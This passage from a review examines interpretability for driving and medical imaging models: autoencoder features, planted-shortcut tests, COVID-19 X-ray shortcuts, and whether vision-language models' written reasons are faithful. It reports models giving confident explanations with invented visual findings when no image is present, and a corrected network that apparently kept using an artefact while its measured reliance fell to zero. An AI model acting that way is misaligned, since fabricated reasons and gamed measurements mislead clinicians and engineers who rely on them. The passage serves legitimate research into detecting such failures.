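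Patching gives much better evidence than a heatmap or a probe that the network uses a feature, but it does not test whether the feature is named correctly. It can also put the network in an unnatural state. In the autoencoder that Motzkus and Bernhard used, at most 64 of 256 features are active at once. A feature may be exactly zero in most scenes, so patching in its average would give it a value it rarely takes.

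### A "car ahead" feature and the traffic lights

Motzkus and Bernhard studied two end-to-end models, mainly one called GTRS. It takes in camera images, the car's speed and acceleration, and a command such as "left", then scores many candidate paths and picks the best. Separate final parts of the network, called heads, predict different aspects of each path, such as whether it avoids collisions, stays on the road, obeys traffic lights and makes progress. The researchers placed the autoencoder just before these heads so they could trace each feature's effect on each prediction.

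To name the features, they grouped those that tended to be active together and looked at the scenes that activated each group most strongly. One group responded to a car directly ahead. Patching showed that features in this group affected every head, which makes some sense because a car in front limits how far one can drive. For paths that would hit the car ahead, the features also influenced the collision heads much more strongly, as one would hope.

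One of these features, number 58, also influenced the traffic-light head. Motzkus and Bernhard suggest that the model learned a correlation, since a car close in front often means a junction or a red light. A model that predicts the state of traffic lights partly from the car ahead could make mistakes when its own car is first in the queue, or when the driver in front runs a red light.

This is a useful hypothesis for testers, but the study does not establish that the feature causes such mistakes. The researchers measured the feature's influence only on the ten scenes that activated it most, so its effect in ordinary traffic could be much smaller. The feature may also represent something broader than its name, such as a queue at a junction. Using it for traffic lights would then be less surprising. The model also scored 0.9987 for obeying traffic lights on the benchmark, so either the correlation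 does little harm or the benchmark has too few scenes in which it would. Testers could find out by collecting scenes with a red light and no car ahead.

The finding for the other model, iPad, was simpler and didn't depend on how anyone interprets a feature. Removing its rear camera image changed none of the features, and the researchers found no measurable gradient from the output back to that camera. An engineer could act on this immediately by dropping the camera or changing the training so that the model uses it.

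### Removing three features

Motzkus and Bernhard then tried to improve GTRS without retraining it. Patching had suggested that feature 177 had a negative influence on several heads. Features 59 and 71 were closely correlated with it and also had considerable influence. They set all three features to zero in every scene and tested the model on NAVSIM, a benchmark of recorded driving. An outside scoring program judged the chosen paths, so the model could not improve its result just by giving its own paths higher ratings.

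| Measure (higher is better) | With autoencoder | Three features removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall driving score | 0.496 | 0.593 | +0.096 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 | +0.130 |
| Driving in the right direction | 0.894 | 0.965 | +0.070 |
| Keeping enough time to avoid a collision | 0.900 | 0.967 | +0.066 |
| Avoiding collisions it would cause | 0.918 | 0.972 | +0.054 |
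| Obeying traffic lights | 0.9987 | 0.9989 | +0.0002 |
| Progress along the route | 0.638 | 0.538 | −0.100 |

The original model, without an autoencoder, scored 0.524. Inserting the autoencoder, which reproduces the activations imperfectly, lowered the score to 0.496. It is therefore fairer to compare the edited model's score of 0.593 with the original 0.524, which gives a gain of 0.069 rather than 0.096. That is still a large gain for such a small change. The edited model drove more cautiously, and in the researchers' examples it replaced risky paths with moderate ones that stayed in the lane.

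It is less clear that interpretability produced the gain. Motzkus and Bernhard do not report removing random features as a control, and their own results suggest that they should have. They had trained several autoencoders and measured the driving score with each one inserted and nothing removed:

| Version of the model | Share of the activations' variation reproduced | Overall driving score |
|---|---|---|
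| Original, no autoencoder | – | 0.524 |
| Autoencoder with 128 features | 98.1% | 0.418 |
| Autoencoder with 256 features (the one used) | 99.5% | 0.497 |
| Autoencoder with 1,024 features, up to 128 active | 99.2% | 0.552 |
| 256 features, three of them removed | – | 0.593 |

The largest of these autoencoders raised the driving score by 0.028, although it was not intended to fix anything. The smallest lowered the score by 0.106 while reproducing 98% of the variation. Small, arbitrary changes to this layer can evidently move the score about as much as the deliberate removal did. A proper control would remove many random sets of three features that are about as active and influential as the chosen ones. If removing these sets rarely produced a score above 0.593, the improvement would be attributable to the analysis.

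The paper also does not report whether the scenes used to choose the features were separate from those used to score the result. There are about 2.8 million ways to choose three features out of 256, and some would help on any given set of scenes by chance. The researchers had a reason for their choice and did not search every combination, so the risk is smaller than it would be in a full search. Choosing the features on one set of drives and scoring the model on another would remove that risk.

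A third comparison would test whether a simpler adjustment could do the same thing as the edit. The model scores progress separately, so an engineer could also make the car more cautious by giving progress less weight when choosing a path. If that produced the same gain, there would be no need to look inside the network. The three removed features are also unnamed in the paper. The edit relied on their measured influence on the heads and did not require anyone to understand what they represent.

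### Recovering an input

Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, ran more controls on their own smaller model. The model uses one front camera, four seconds of the car's past motion, and the intended route, given as straight, left or right. It generates 50 paths for the next five seconds and selects the one it predicts will be closest to what the human driver did. Its average error was 1.40 metres on recorded drives from the company Waymo, slightly lower than the 1.48 to 1.50 metres of three comparable models.

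The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations just before the model proposes paths. They then sorted features that tended to be active in the same scenes into four groups, two for driving straight, one for left turns and one for right turns. They could recover the intended route from the most active group in a scene with 98.3% accuracy, though they hadn't used the route to form the groups.

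The route was one of the network's inputs, and it fed into the activations that the autoencoder was trained on. The result shows that the route information was still present after four layers of processing and that the autoencoder represented it in an organized form. It does not show that the network worked out the route from the road. The two groups for driving straight separated slow from fast driving, but speed was also available from the past motion.

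The overall accuracy is also inflated because most scenes involve driving straight. Accuracy was 99.8% for straight driving, 92.9% for left turns and 86.4% for right turns. These figures imply that between about 78% and 89% of the scenes were straight, so always guessing "straight" would be right that often.

Gagvani and colleagues recognised the problem and measured how much the features depended on the camera. They ran each of 9,000 images with all three routes and with two versions of the past motion, one for a stopped car and one for a car moving steadily at about 6 metres per second. They then split the variation in the features into the parts due to each input and to interactions, where the effect of one input depends on another. For example, a red light may have a larger effect when the car is moving than when it is stopped.

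| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Image alone | 14.3% |
| Route alone | 26.1% |
| Past motion alone | 24.0% |
| Route and past motion interacting | 16.9% |
| Interactions that involve the image | 18.5% |

The image contributed to about a third of the variation, including its interactions with the other inputs. The other two thirds came from the route and the past motion, which the model receives as just 99 numbers. These shares partly reflect the test's design, which gave every route equal weight. Most real driving is straight, so the image might account for more of the variation on a normal drive. A small share of the variation can still matter a great deal, because a feature for red lights could be inactive in most scenes but decisive in a few.

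### Changing the picture and changing the feature

The researchers edited images to find features that respond to particular things in view. They used one AI model to propose a suitable change to a scene and another to make it. This produced 615 edited scenes, including 193 in which a green light turned red, 145 with an added pedestrian and 46 with an added stop sign. The route and past motion stayed the same, so any change in the features had to come from the image. In one example, turning the light red changed the chosen path from driving on to stopping.

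The researchers measured each feature in two ways. They recorded how much its activity rose or fell when something that should make the car stop appeared in the picture. They also strengthened the feature directly, without changing the picture, and recorded how much the car braked. If a feature represents "red light" and the planner uses it to brake, both numbers should be positive.

The two measures agreed in sign in 61% of cases, compared with about half if they were unrelated. Their correlation was 0.172, so one accounts for only about 3% of the variation in the other. Gagvani and colleagues call the relationship positive but moderate, which seems to overstate its strength. An engineer who found a feature that responded to red lights could not assume that strengthening it would make the car brake.

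Poor edits may explain part of the mismatch. In one failed example, the editing model added a stop sign but also warped the street and deleted parked cars. However, a further check that used no edited images also gave uneven results. The researchers compared how each feature normally varied with the car's behaviour and how that behaviour changed when they strengthened the feature. The correlation between the two was 0.686 for sideways movement, 0.434 for braking and −0.289 for the sharpness of curves. Features that normally accompanied sharper curves tended, if anything, to make the path straighter when strengthened.

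Feature 137 had a strong effect on braking. Strengthening it increased braking in all 64 scenes tested. Yet the researchers had labelled its group "high-speed straight driving", and the scenes that activated this group most involved slightly less braking than average. The label did not suggest the feature's effect, as with the chest X-ray feature labelled as being about telephone calls, so engineers need to test each feature's effect directly.

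Finally, the researchers used the features to help the model choose better among its 50 paths. They trained a small add-on to correct the model's predictions and, unlike Motzkus and Bernhard, compared it with versions that did not use the autoencoder's features:

| Input to the add-on | Reduction in path error |
|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder features | 3.44% |
| Original activations | 2.74% |
| Features from a new encoder, trained only for this task | 2.86% |

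The add-on achieved about 80% of the 3.44% gain with the original activations. Without these controls, the whole gain could have been credited to interpretable features. The autoencoder's advantage over the better control is less than a centimetre on an average error of 1.40 metres, and the paper does not report how much the results vary when the add-on is retrained.

### Why recorded drives are not enough

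Both studies tested their models on recorded drives. Researchers call this open-loop testing, because the model's choices do not affect what it sees next. The model proposes a path, a program scores it, and the test moves on to the next recorded scene. On a road, the car would follow that path, which would change the next image.

Tests on recorded driving can miss a small, steady error. Suppose an edit to a network makes it aim the car 0.2 degrees too far to the left at 15 metres per second. Over a five-second prediction, the path drifts by about 26 centimetres, which barely affects the network's score. The next recorded image then shows the car back where the human driver kept it. On the road, the same error would move the car a metre sideways after 20 seconds unless the network corrected it. Recordings of careful drivers contain few images from a car drifting out of its lane, so they cannot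 be used to test whether the network would correct the drift. To address this problem when training PilotNet, NVIDIA's engineers added artificial images from off-centre positions, paired with steering commands that would bring the car back.

Other road users also react to the car. Removing the three features from GTRS lowered its progress score by 0.10, and some drivers behind a slower car may brake late or overtake. Drivers in a recording can't react this way. Newer benchmarks generate some possible next steps of a scene, which brings them closer to real driving, but Motzkus and Bernhard themselves describe NAVSIM as open-loop. Their claim that the edit improved "closed-loop behavior" therefore goes beyond their evidence.

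Gagvani and colleagues also cite two earlier studies in which models did well on tests with recorded drives using little more than the car's own past motion. A car that has been slowing down for two seconds will probably keep slowing down, so a model can predict the human driver's path without detecting the red light. The human starts the braking in a recording, but on the road the model has to start it, and the past motion of a car that hasn't begun to brake doesn't indicate that it should. An edit that made a model rely more on past motion could improve its score on recorded drives and make the car more dangerous.

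Gagvani and colleagues list the lack of closed-loop tests among their study's limitations. The obvious next step is to have the edited model drive in a simulator where other vehicles respond, with the unedited model and random edits as controls. The results would not be conclusive, because simulated streets differ from real ones. But a simulator would at least expose an edit that makes the car drift before anyone tries it on public roads, where companies such as Wayve already run end-to-end models.

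## Can interpretability methods expose a shortcut that nobody suspected?

A hospital that suspects a network of relying on chest drains can compare the network's results on X-rays with and without drains. The case for looking inside networks is stronger for shortcuts nobody has thought of, because nobody will have written a test for them. A claim that a method "detects shortcuts" can mean that it confirms a suspected shortcut, finds one that nobody suspected, or removes one. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, point out that successes in detecting shortcuts have often involved ones that researchers already knew about or suspected.

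### Planting a shortcut

To test whether a method reveals shortcuts, researchers need a network that definitely uses one. They usually make it themselves:

1. Add an artefact, such as a hospital's tag, to the training images of one class.
2. Train one network on these images and a second on unaltered images.
3. Add the artefact to new images, and confirm that it changes the first network's answers but not the second's.
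4. Apply the interpretability method to both networks, and ask whether the results would alert someone who had not been told about the artefact.

Adebayo and colleagues did this with X-rays of hands, which the network sorted into five stages of growth, X-rays of knees with arthritis, and photographs of dogs. The artefacts were a tag reading "MGH", a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. For the third step, they used this score:

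$$\text{spurious score}=P\big(f(x^{+})=j\;\big|\;f(x)\neq j\big)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the class the network chooses for image $x$, $x^{+}$ is the same image with the artefact added, and $j$ is the class that had the artefact in training. If a network puts 100 hand X-rays in classes other than "pre-puberty", and adding the tag moves 90 of them into "pre-puberty", the score is 0.9. The researchers treated a network as relying on an artefact if it scored above 0.85, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for every artefact.

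They then compared heatmaps by structural similarity, counting 0.2–0.4 as weak, 0.5–0.7 as moderate and more than 0.75 as high. These are the results for hand X-rays:

| Heatmaps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network that uses the tag, and an ideal map marking only the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal network shown the tag, and the same ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
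| Network that uses the blur, and an ideal map marking only the blur | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Network that uses the tag and normal network, on images without the tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The heatmaps marked the tag when the network used it, but they also marked it for the normal network, even though the tag rarely changed that network's answers. A developer who saw the tag highlighted could not tell which kind of network had produced the heatmap. The heatmaps barely showed the blur, even though the researchers knew where to look.

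The last row simulates a developer who has only ordinary images without the tag. Three of the methods produced quite different heatmaps for the two networks. This difference would be of little use as a warning, because a developer would not have a normal network for comparison, and heatmaps can differ this much just because a network is retrained, as in the chest X-ray tests described earlier.

Concept vectors raised fewer false alarms. When the researchers used TCAV to test for the tag or the stripes, the scores correctly showed that the network relied on them, though TCAV also performed poorly on the blur. When they tested only for concepts that radiologists use, such as finger joints and the wrist, the scores did not differ significantly between the two networks and so did not reveal the tag. The researchers also tried a method that cuts images into segments and uses them as candidate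 concepts. It isolated the tag in only 25% of the test images and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

### What people noticed

Adebayo and colleagues also recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned one group about possible artefacts. Some participants saw only the classifier's predictions, while others also saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, TCAV scores, or the training images that had most influenced a prediction. The median ratings were:

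| Explanation | Normal network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Network with shortcut, no warning | Network with shortcut, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the participants who had both a warning and TCAV scores rejected the faulty network. The researchers conclude that no method was effective without a warning. That is fair if "effective" means that people reject the network, but SmoothGrad and TCAV made unwarned participants more doubtful. Their median rating for the faulty network was 3 instead of 4, while their median for the normal network stayed at 4. A rating of 3 would probably not stop anyone from using the network. Radiologists looking at X-rays might notice more, or less, than these participants did with dog images.

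*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that explanations often do contain substantial information about a network's reliance on an artefact, but that people often cannot see it. If so, software might be able to detect shortcuts from heatmaps that look normal to a developer.

### Later tests with planted artefacts

Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023), in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, tested a wider range of methods on networks trained to detect an enlarged heart in chest X-rays from CheXpert. They added a hospital tag, bright vertical lines or a slanted obstruction to 0, 20, 50, 80 or 100% of the positive training images and the same share of the positive test images. The networks' AUC rose as the artefact became more common, and almost reached 1 at 100%. Anyone who looked only at the test results would have thought the shortcut had improved the network.

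Sun and colleagues mainly scored each method by the share of the artefact's pixels that fell among the brightest 10% of the heatmap, using only images where the artefact changed the network's answer. SHAP did best among the methods that explain an existing network, marking the tag very well but the lines poorly. Guided Backprop scored about the same whether or not the network relied on the artefact. Attri-Net, a network designed to be interpretable, struck the best balance. It draws a map for each disease and bases its diagnosis on those maps. Sun and colleagues see this as support for Rudin's argument for interpretable models, but Attri-Net was the only such model they tested. They also knew where each artefact was, so the study measured how well the methods confirm a known shortcut and didn't test whether they can find an unknown one.

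*Attri-Net* (2024) comes closer to discovery. After the model was trained on X-rays with a planted tag, its global explanation for an enlarged heart visibly contained the tag's text, "CXR-ROOM1". A developer who had never heard of the tag would probably notice that. The text was also faintly visible in the explanation for fluid in the lungs, although the researchers had added the tag only to X-rays showing an enlarged heart, which often occurs together with fluid in the lungs.

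The same kind of false alarm has since appeared in a larger test, the watermark experiment described earlier. Clark and colleagues' heatmaps highlighted the watermarks whether or not the networks had learned to use them. One of their methods was layer-wise relevance propagation, with the same settings that other researchers had used when they famously found that a network appeared to recognise horses by a photographer's watermark. The methods assigned much less importance to the watermarks when Clark and colleagues reversed the brightness scale so that bright pixels had low values. The horse heatmaps alone were therefore weak evidence that the network relied on the watermark, although it may have done so.

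A concept-based search has had more encouraging results on real X-rays. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* reports that "wiring" was among the top concepts a model used to separate normal from abnormal chest X-rays. The images that best matched this concept showed pacemaker wires and heart-monitoring leads. Nobody had planted these devices in the images, but researchers already knew that medical devices could be shortcuts.

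### COVID-19 X-rays

Early in the pandemic, several groups published networks that seemed to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays very accurately. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks in the same way. Their 408 positive images came from figures in scientific papers and other online sources, and the negatives from the 112,120 X-rays in the NIH collection. Any consistent difference between the two sources therefore predicted the disease perfectly.

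The network lost half its predictive performance on X-rays from Valencia, Spain. A network trained on the Spanish images also did badly on the original ones, even though its positive and negative training images came from the same region. DeGrave and colleagues ruled out some other explanations. Simpler models had the same problem, and the gap remained when the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it.

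The external test revealed the failure and its size without anyone having to guess the cause. The heatmaps then suggested causes. They sometimes marked the lungs, but often marked the left-right markers, arrows and other annotations, the image edges and the shoulders. The researchers also trained a generative network to redraw negative X-rays to look positive and positive ones to look negative. The network changed the lungs, as it should have, but also frequently changed the markers and the image borders.

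They checked these suggestions by editing X-rays. Swapping the markers between a positive and a negative image multiplied the negative image's predicted odds of COVID-19 by about a million (a rise of 13.85 in log odds) and divided the positive image's odds by about 280 (a fall of 5.63). Moving the shoulders in a negative image to its top corners multiplied the odds by about 700. As a control, the researchers made 1,000 random edits of the same size for each test, and almost none had as large an effect.

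The explanations therefore produced specific candidates, which the edits confirmed. The markers were hardly a surprise, since the 2018 pneumonia study had already made them well known. Few people, however, would have thought to test the position of the shoulders. Simply averaging the images, without explaining a network, might have revealed that too. When DeGrave and colleagues averaged all the images from each source, they could see the differences in markers and borders.

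The researchers also warn that an external test can miss a shortcut that works at both the original and the new hospitals. Networks could identify a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam entered from the front or the back, almost as well at new hospitals as at the original ones. If either is related to COVID-19 at both sites, a network can use it and still pass the test. The researchers conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of disease. This is plausible, but they did not measure how much of the remaining performance came from shortcuts of this kind.

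### From finding a shortcut to removing it

Reveal2Revise is a procedure that covers the whole process. Pahde and colleagues extended it in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* and tested it on four kinds of medical data. It works as follows:

1. **Find outliers.** For every image in a class, software calculates how much each pixel, or each unit in a layer, contributed to the answer. It then groups images with similar results. A small, separate group may be one that the network classifies for an unusual reason. Software can also group the units instead of the images.
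2. **Model the shortcut.** A person looks at the group and decides whether its images share an artefact. If they do, software computes a concept vector for it.
3. **Retrieve affected images.** A person checks the images that best match the vector, and the corrected labels improve it, as described earlier.
4. **Correct the network.** One option is further training with a penalty for using the artefact.
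5. **Test again**, on images with and without the artefact.

For the correction that worked best overall on convolutional networks, the training loss is:

$$L=L_{\text{class}}+\lambda\,\big(\nabla g(a(x))\cdot v\big)^2$$

The first term penalises wrong answers. The expression in brackets is the sensitivity that TCAV uses, computed for the artefact's vector $v$. The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

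No single way of finding outliers worked for every artefact. In skin photographs, grouping images by pixels revealed a black circle like the edge of a microscope's view. Rulers appeared in different places in different photographs, so only grouping images by the importance of units revealed them. A very common shortcut may not look like an outlier. When the researchers added noise to half of the heart recordings from patients with a thickened heart muscle, the noisy recordings looked like a normal group. Another method, which describes the typical patterns within a class, did separate them.

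Retrieval worked well in a suitable layer. In one network, the vector for pacemakers ranked X-rays with an AUC of 0.98 in the tenth convolution layer but only 0.70 in the fourth. A change in brightness was easy to detect in every layer tested. These results roughly fit an earlier finding, described in *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, that diffuse shortcuts appear in a network's early layers and localised ones in later layers. The top-ranked images also included some with rulers and pacemakers that the existing labels had missed.

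The table gives accuracy before and after the penalty training. "With artefact" means the researchers added the artefact to test images of every class.

| Data and planted artefact | Convolutional network, clean images | Convolutional network, with artefact | Transformer, with artefact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin photographs, black circle | 0.87 → 0.86 | 0.28 → 0.76 | 0.27 → 0.31 |
| Images of the gut, timestamp | 0.97 → 0.97 | 0.62 → 0.96 | 0.42 → 0.42 |
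| Chest X-rays, extra brightness | 0.81 → 0.82 | 0.44 → 0.79 | 0.25 → 0.31 |
| Heart recordings, noise | 0.96 → 0.96 | 0.94 → 0.96 | – |

The convolutional networks improved greatly on the three image datasets. For the heart recordings, the network had to distinguish many conditions, so the false alarm rate for thickened heart muscle is more informative than accuracy. With the noise present, that rate fell from 0.43 to 0.09.

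The transformers hardly improved, yet their measured sensitivity to the artefact fell to 0.00 on all three datasets. A developer who checked only the concept measurement would have thought they were fixed. The penalty trains the network to reduce that number, which it can apparently do while still using the artefact in some other way. The measurement can also mislead in the opposite direction. A simpler correction, which removes the vector's component from the activations, cut the false alarms on heart recordings from 0.43 to 0.02, but the TCAV measure of reliance rose slightly. The fifth step therefore has to test the network's answers as well as its representations.

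That simpler correction can also sharply reduce accuracy. In one network for skin photographs, accuracy on clean images fell from 0.85 to 0.42, probably because the vector overlapped with features that the network legitimately needed.

People had to make the most important decisions, judging whether an unusual group reflected an artefact or a rare but valid sign, checking the retrieved images, and choosing what the network should unlearn. For melanoma, the outliers included units that responded to a bluish tint. Pahde and colleagues treat the tint as an artefact, but dermatologists regard a blue-white veil over a mole as a warning sign. Someone with medical training would therefore need to look at the images.

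The study is good evidence that traces of a shortcut can be found without labels for it, but weaker evidence that someone unaware of the shortcut would recognise those traces. As in the melanoma audit described earlier, the researchers had planted some of the artefacts and knew about others, such as rulers and plasters, from previous work. Their analysis also found white hairs and reddened skin, which were not on their list of artefacts, but the accuracy figures cover only the planted artefacts and so do not show what correcting for these two would achieve.

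### Cheaper checks

In these experiments, researchers added, removed or swapped an artefact to show that a network used it. A developer who already suspects an artefact can confirm it the same way, without a heatmap. Explanations may be more useful for suggesting what to test.

| Check | Does someone have to suspect the shortcut? | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Results by subgroup | Yes, and label the images for it | Failures in groups with few images |
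| Images from a new hospital | No | Shortcuts that work at both hospitals |
| Edited images | Yes | Artefacts that nobody thought to edit |
| Screening the training data | In part | Differences that the screening does not cover |
| Grouping images by explanation | No, but someone has to recognise it | Shortcuts so common that they look normal |

Subgroup results are easy to understand, but the important groups are often very small. If only ten test images show a collapsed lung without a drain, one error changes the accuracy for that group by ten percentage points. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, Delzer and Bender (2026) compared methods for correcting networks under such conditions, with little data and very strong shortcuts. Methods that used explanations generally did better than the others. The most consistent method adds edited images to the training data.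 Bender helped invent it, so other researchers need to confirm the result.

Delzer and Bender also tested cases where nobody has labelled the images that contain the artefact. They created the labels automatically by grouping heatmaps, the same idea as in the first step of Reveal2Revise. This worked poorly for complex features and very small groups. The rare groups also had too few images to choose reliably between corrected networks. Both problems are likely in hospitals, where an unsuspected shortcut has no labels by definition.

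Testing a model on a new hospital's images requires no such labels, but a poor result does not tell developers what to fix. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) similarly argues that methods that detect and quantify shortcut learning provide little information for reducing it. Edited images can help, and *RoentMod* (2025) presents a model that modifies chest X-rays to identify and correct shortcuts.

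Developers can also look for shortcuts before they train a diagnostic model. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* describes free software that summarises a collection of X-rays and flags some for manual review. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses networks that each detect one kind of difference, such as sharpness or contrast. If such a network can separate the positive X-rays from the negative ones, the dataset contains that shortcut. The paper reports sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a popular public dataset, but neither in three datasets curated by medical professionals. DeGrave and colleagues took their Spanish positive images from one of those three, BIMCV, and combined them with negative images from another Spanish collection. Their networks still learned shortcuts, so a dataset that passes the screening can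 become unsafe when developers merge it with another.

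## Can a model's written reasons replace measurement?

Many newer medical and driving models output written reasons along with a diagnosis or a path. A medical model might write that the heart's outline is unusually wide, then answer "yes" to a question about an enlarged heart. Like a heatmap, a written reason can be plausible without being faithful to how the model reached its answer. If written reasons were reliable, a hospital could read them and would have little need for probes or sparse autoencoders.

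### How a model produces its reasons

Most of these systems are vision-language models. One network turns the image into lists of numbers, and a language model uses those numbers and the question to generate text. Training makes the model more likely to produce the text in its training examples. It does not compare that text with the model's internal computation, so a model can learn to write good explanations that do not describe how it reached its answer.

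*Alpamayo-R1* (2025) presents an NVIDIA driving model that writes a short reason before it plans a path. The developers trained it on 700,000 video segments with written reasons. AI models such as GPT-5 wrote most of these reasons, using the two seconds of video before each decision and the six seconds after it, which showed what the human driver did. Alpamayo therefore learned from explanations of human driving written with hindsight.

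A separate part of the network produces the path. Every layer of this part has access to stored activations for both the written reason and the camera images (*Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs*, 2026). So the path can depend directly on the images, even if the reason has no effect on it.

### Removing the image

Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, collected 175 medical questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. GPT-5 got 66.3% right with the images and 37.7% without them, compared with 20% for guessing. It apparently used the answer options, because its score without images fell to 20% when the researchers replaced all the wrong options with irrelevant ones. They also read the models' explanations and found that some supported correct answers with invented visual findings.

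Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, asked the leading models of late 2025 about images without supplying the images. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. The researchers also trained a small language model, which could not take images, on the text of a chest X-ray benchmark. It beat the leading models on new questions, beat radiologists by more than 10% on average, and wrote explanations that were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference explanations.

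How much a model can answer without images depends heavily on the questions. In *SurgCheck* (2026), a model's accuracy in naming surgical actions fell only from 79.4% to 72.6% without images. In *RadImageNet-VQA* (2025), accuracy on open-ended questions about CT and MRI scans dropped to 2–10%. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports that 2,190 of 4,751 questions were answered correctly without the image by at least one of five newer models. Chance inflates that figure, because five independent guesses at a four-option question would include a correct one 76% of the time.

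*Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) introduced DriveBench, a driving benchmark with 19,200 frames and 20,498 question-answer pairs. It tests models on clear images, images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as fog and camera failure, and completely black images. On multiple-choice questions about how nearby objects were moving, GPT-4o scored 59.0% with clear images and 59.5% with black ones. The questions gave each object's position in the picture, which helps predict its movement. The largest version of Qwen2-VL, however, fell from 60.0% to 23.5%.

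An AI grader also scored GPT-4o's written answers to planning questions almost as high with black images (73.2 out of 100) as with clear ones (75.8). Advice such as keeping a safe distance is reasonable on almost any road, so a grader can give it a high score even if it isn't based on the scene. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists later benchmarks that extend these tests to winter roads and radar data.

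### Swapping the image

A model that answers well without an image may still use the image when it has one. To test this, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, kept the question the same and swapped in another patient's X-ray. In some swaps the new patient also had the finding in question, or also lacked it, so the correct answer stayed the same. In others the correct answer reversed. The table covers only questions that each system had first answered correctly:

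| System | Answers changed when they should stay the same | Answers changed when they should reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 22.3% | 53.6% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 23.9% | 53.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 25.7% | 48.4% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 13.6% | 15.0% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0% | 0% |
| Classifier that uses only the image | 17.7% | 59.5% |

LLaVA-Med answered "yes" to every question. Mistral's answers changed about equally often in both conditions, so they did not depend on the finding. The other three language models used the image but kept about half of their answers when they should have reversed them. This does not show that they ignored the image half the time, because the classifier in the last row, which has no text input, also kept about 40% of its answers. It presumably often misread the new X-ray.

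### Rewording the question

*PSF-Med* pairs 26,850 chest X-ray questions with 92,856 rewordings that another AI model judged to have the same meaning. Across nine models, rewording changed 3% to 37% of answers. Replacing a word with a synonym, such as "pneumothorax" with "collapsed lung", changed 6–8% of answers. Rephrasing "Is there X?" as something like "Is there any sign of X?" changed 25–35%.

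A model can give consistent answers without using the image. On 2,499 questions about whether a finding was present, the larger MedGemma model changed its answer least often under rewording (9.4%), but it also kept the same answer for 85.0% of them when the image was blank. The paper suggests a trade-off between consistency and use of the image, but the evidence is limited. It comes from three models, and on the wider set of questions from the same hospital, the larger MedGemma was less consistent than the smaller one.

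The researchers then looked for a cause inside the smaller MedGemma. They compared its sparse autoencoder features for the two wordings in 158 cases where rewording had changed its answer. Feature 3818 responded to formal language. Its activity was 342 for "Is there radiographic evidence of X?" but 68 for "Any evidence of X here?", so it was not simply detecting the word "evidence". Formal wording made the model more likely to answer "no".

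Removing the change in this feature closed an average of 45% of the gap that rewording had opened between the scores for "yes" and "no", and restored the original answer in 23 of the 158 cases. Switching the feature off for every question reduced changed answers from 15.6% to 10.8% and lowered accuracy by 1.3 percentage points. Switching off random features had no effect. Rewriting every question to fit one template, which is much simpler and requires no access to the network's activations, reduced changed answers to 12.4%, two thirds of the improvement from switching the feature off.

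*PSF-Med* tested models' answers rather than their written reasons, but it found that a question's wording can affect the answer, which a written reason could easily omit. A model might answer a formal question with "no, the heart is of normal size" when a casual question about the same X-ray would have produced a "yes". A radiologist who read only the reason would not learn that the wording had affected the answer.

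### Editing the reasons

If an answer depends on the written reason, changing the reason should change the answer. Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues (2026), in *Position, Not Provenance*, tested this on two medical models, with 1,000 questions each. An AI model changed one clinical detail in the reasoning, such as "present" to "absent", and worked out which answer the new version implied. The researchers then made each medical model continue from the edited text as if the text were its own. In a separate condition, they presented the same text as outside evidence.

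| | LLaVA-Med | MedGemma |
|---|---|---|
| Answer follows the edit, placed as the model's own reasoning | 73.5% | 61.6% |
| Answer follows the edit, presented as outside evidence | 33.3% | 55.9% |
| Answer changes after rewording that keeps the meaning | 3.3% | 0.5% |
| Answer follows an edit to whether a finding is present | 86.0% | 74.3% |
| Answer follows an edit to left or right | 17.2% | 47.4% |

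The last three rows also use the model's own reasoning. These results are among the best evidence in favour of written reasons, since most answers followed the edited text and very few changed when the text was only reworded. The low scores for left and right are worrying because confusing the two can lead a surgeon to operate on the wrong side. However, those scores come from only 29 and 38 questions.

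The test is easier to pass when the reason almost contains the answer. If the edited text states that there is no mass, the model only has to repeat this to answer a question about a mass. Passing also doesn't show that the reason was based on the image. LLaVA-Med followed edits to its reasoning more often than MedGemma did, but in the X-ray swaps it answered "yes" regardless of the image.

For driving, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, edited the reasons of four models and measured how far the planned path moved. They subtracted the movement that rewording alone would cause:

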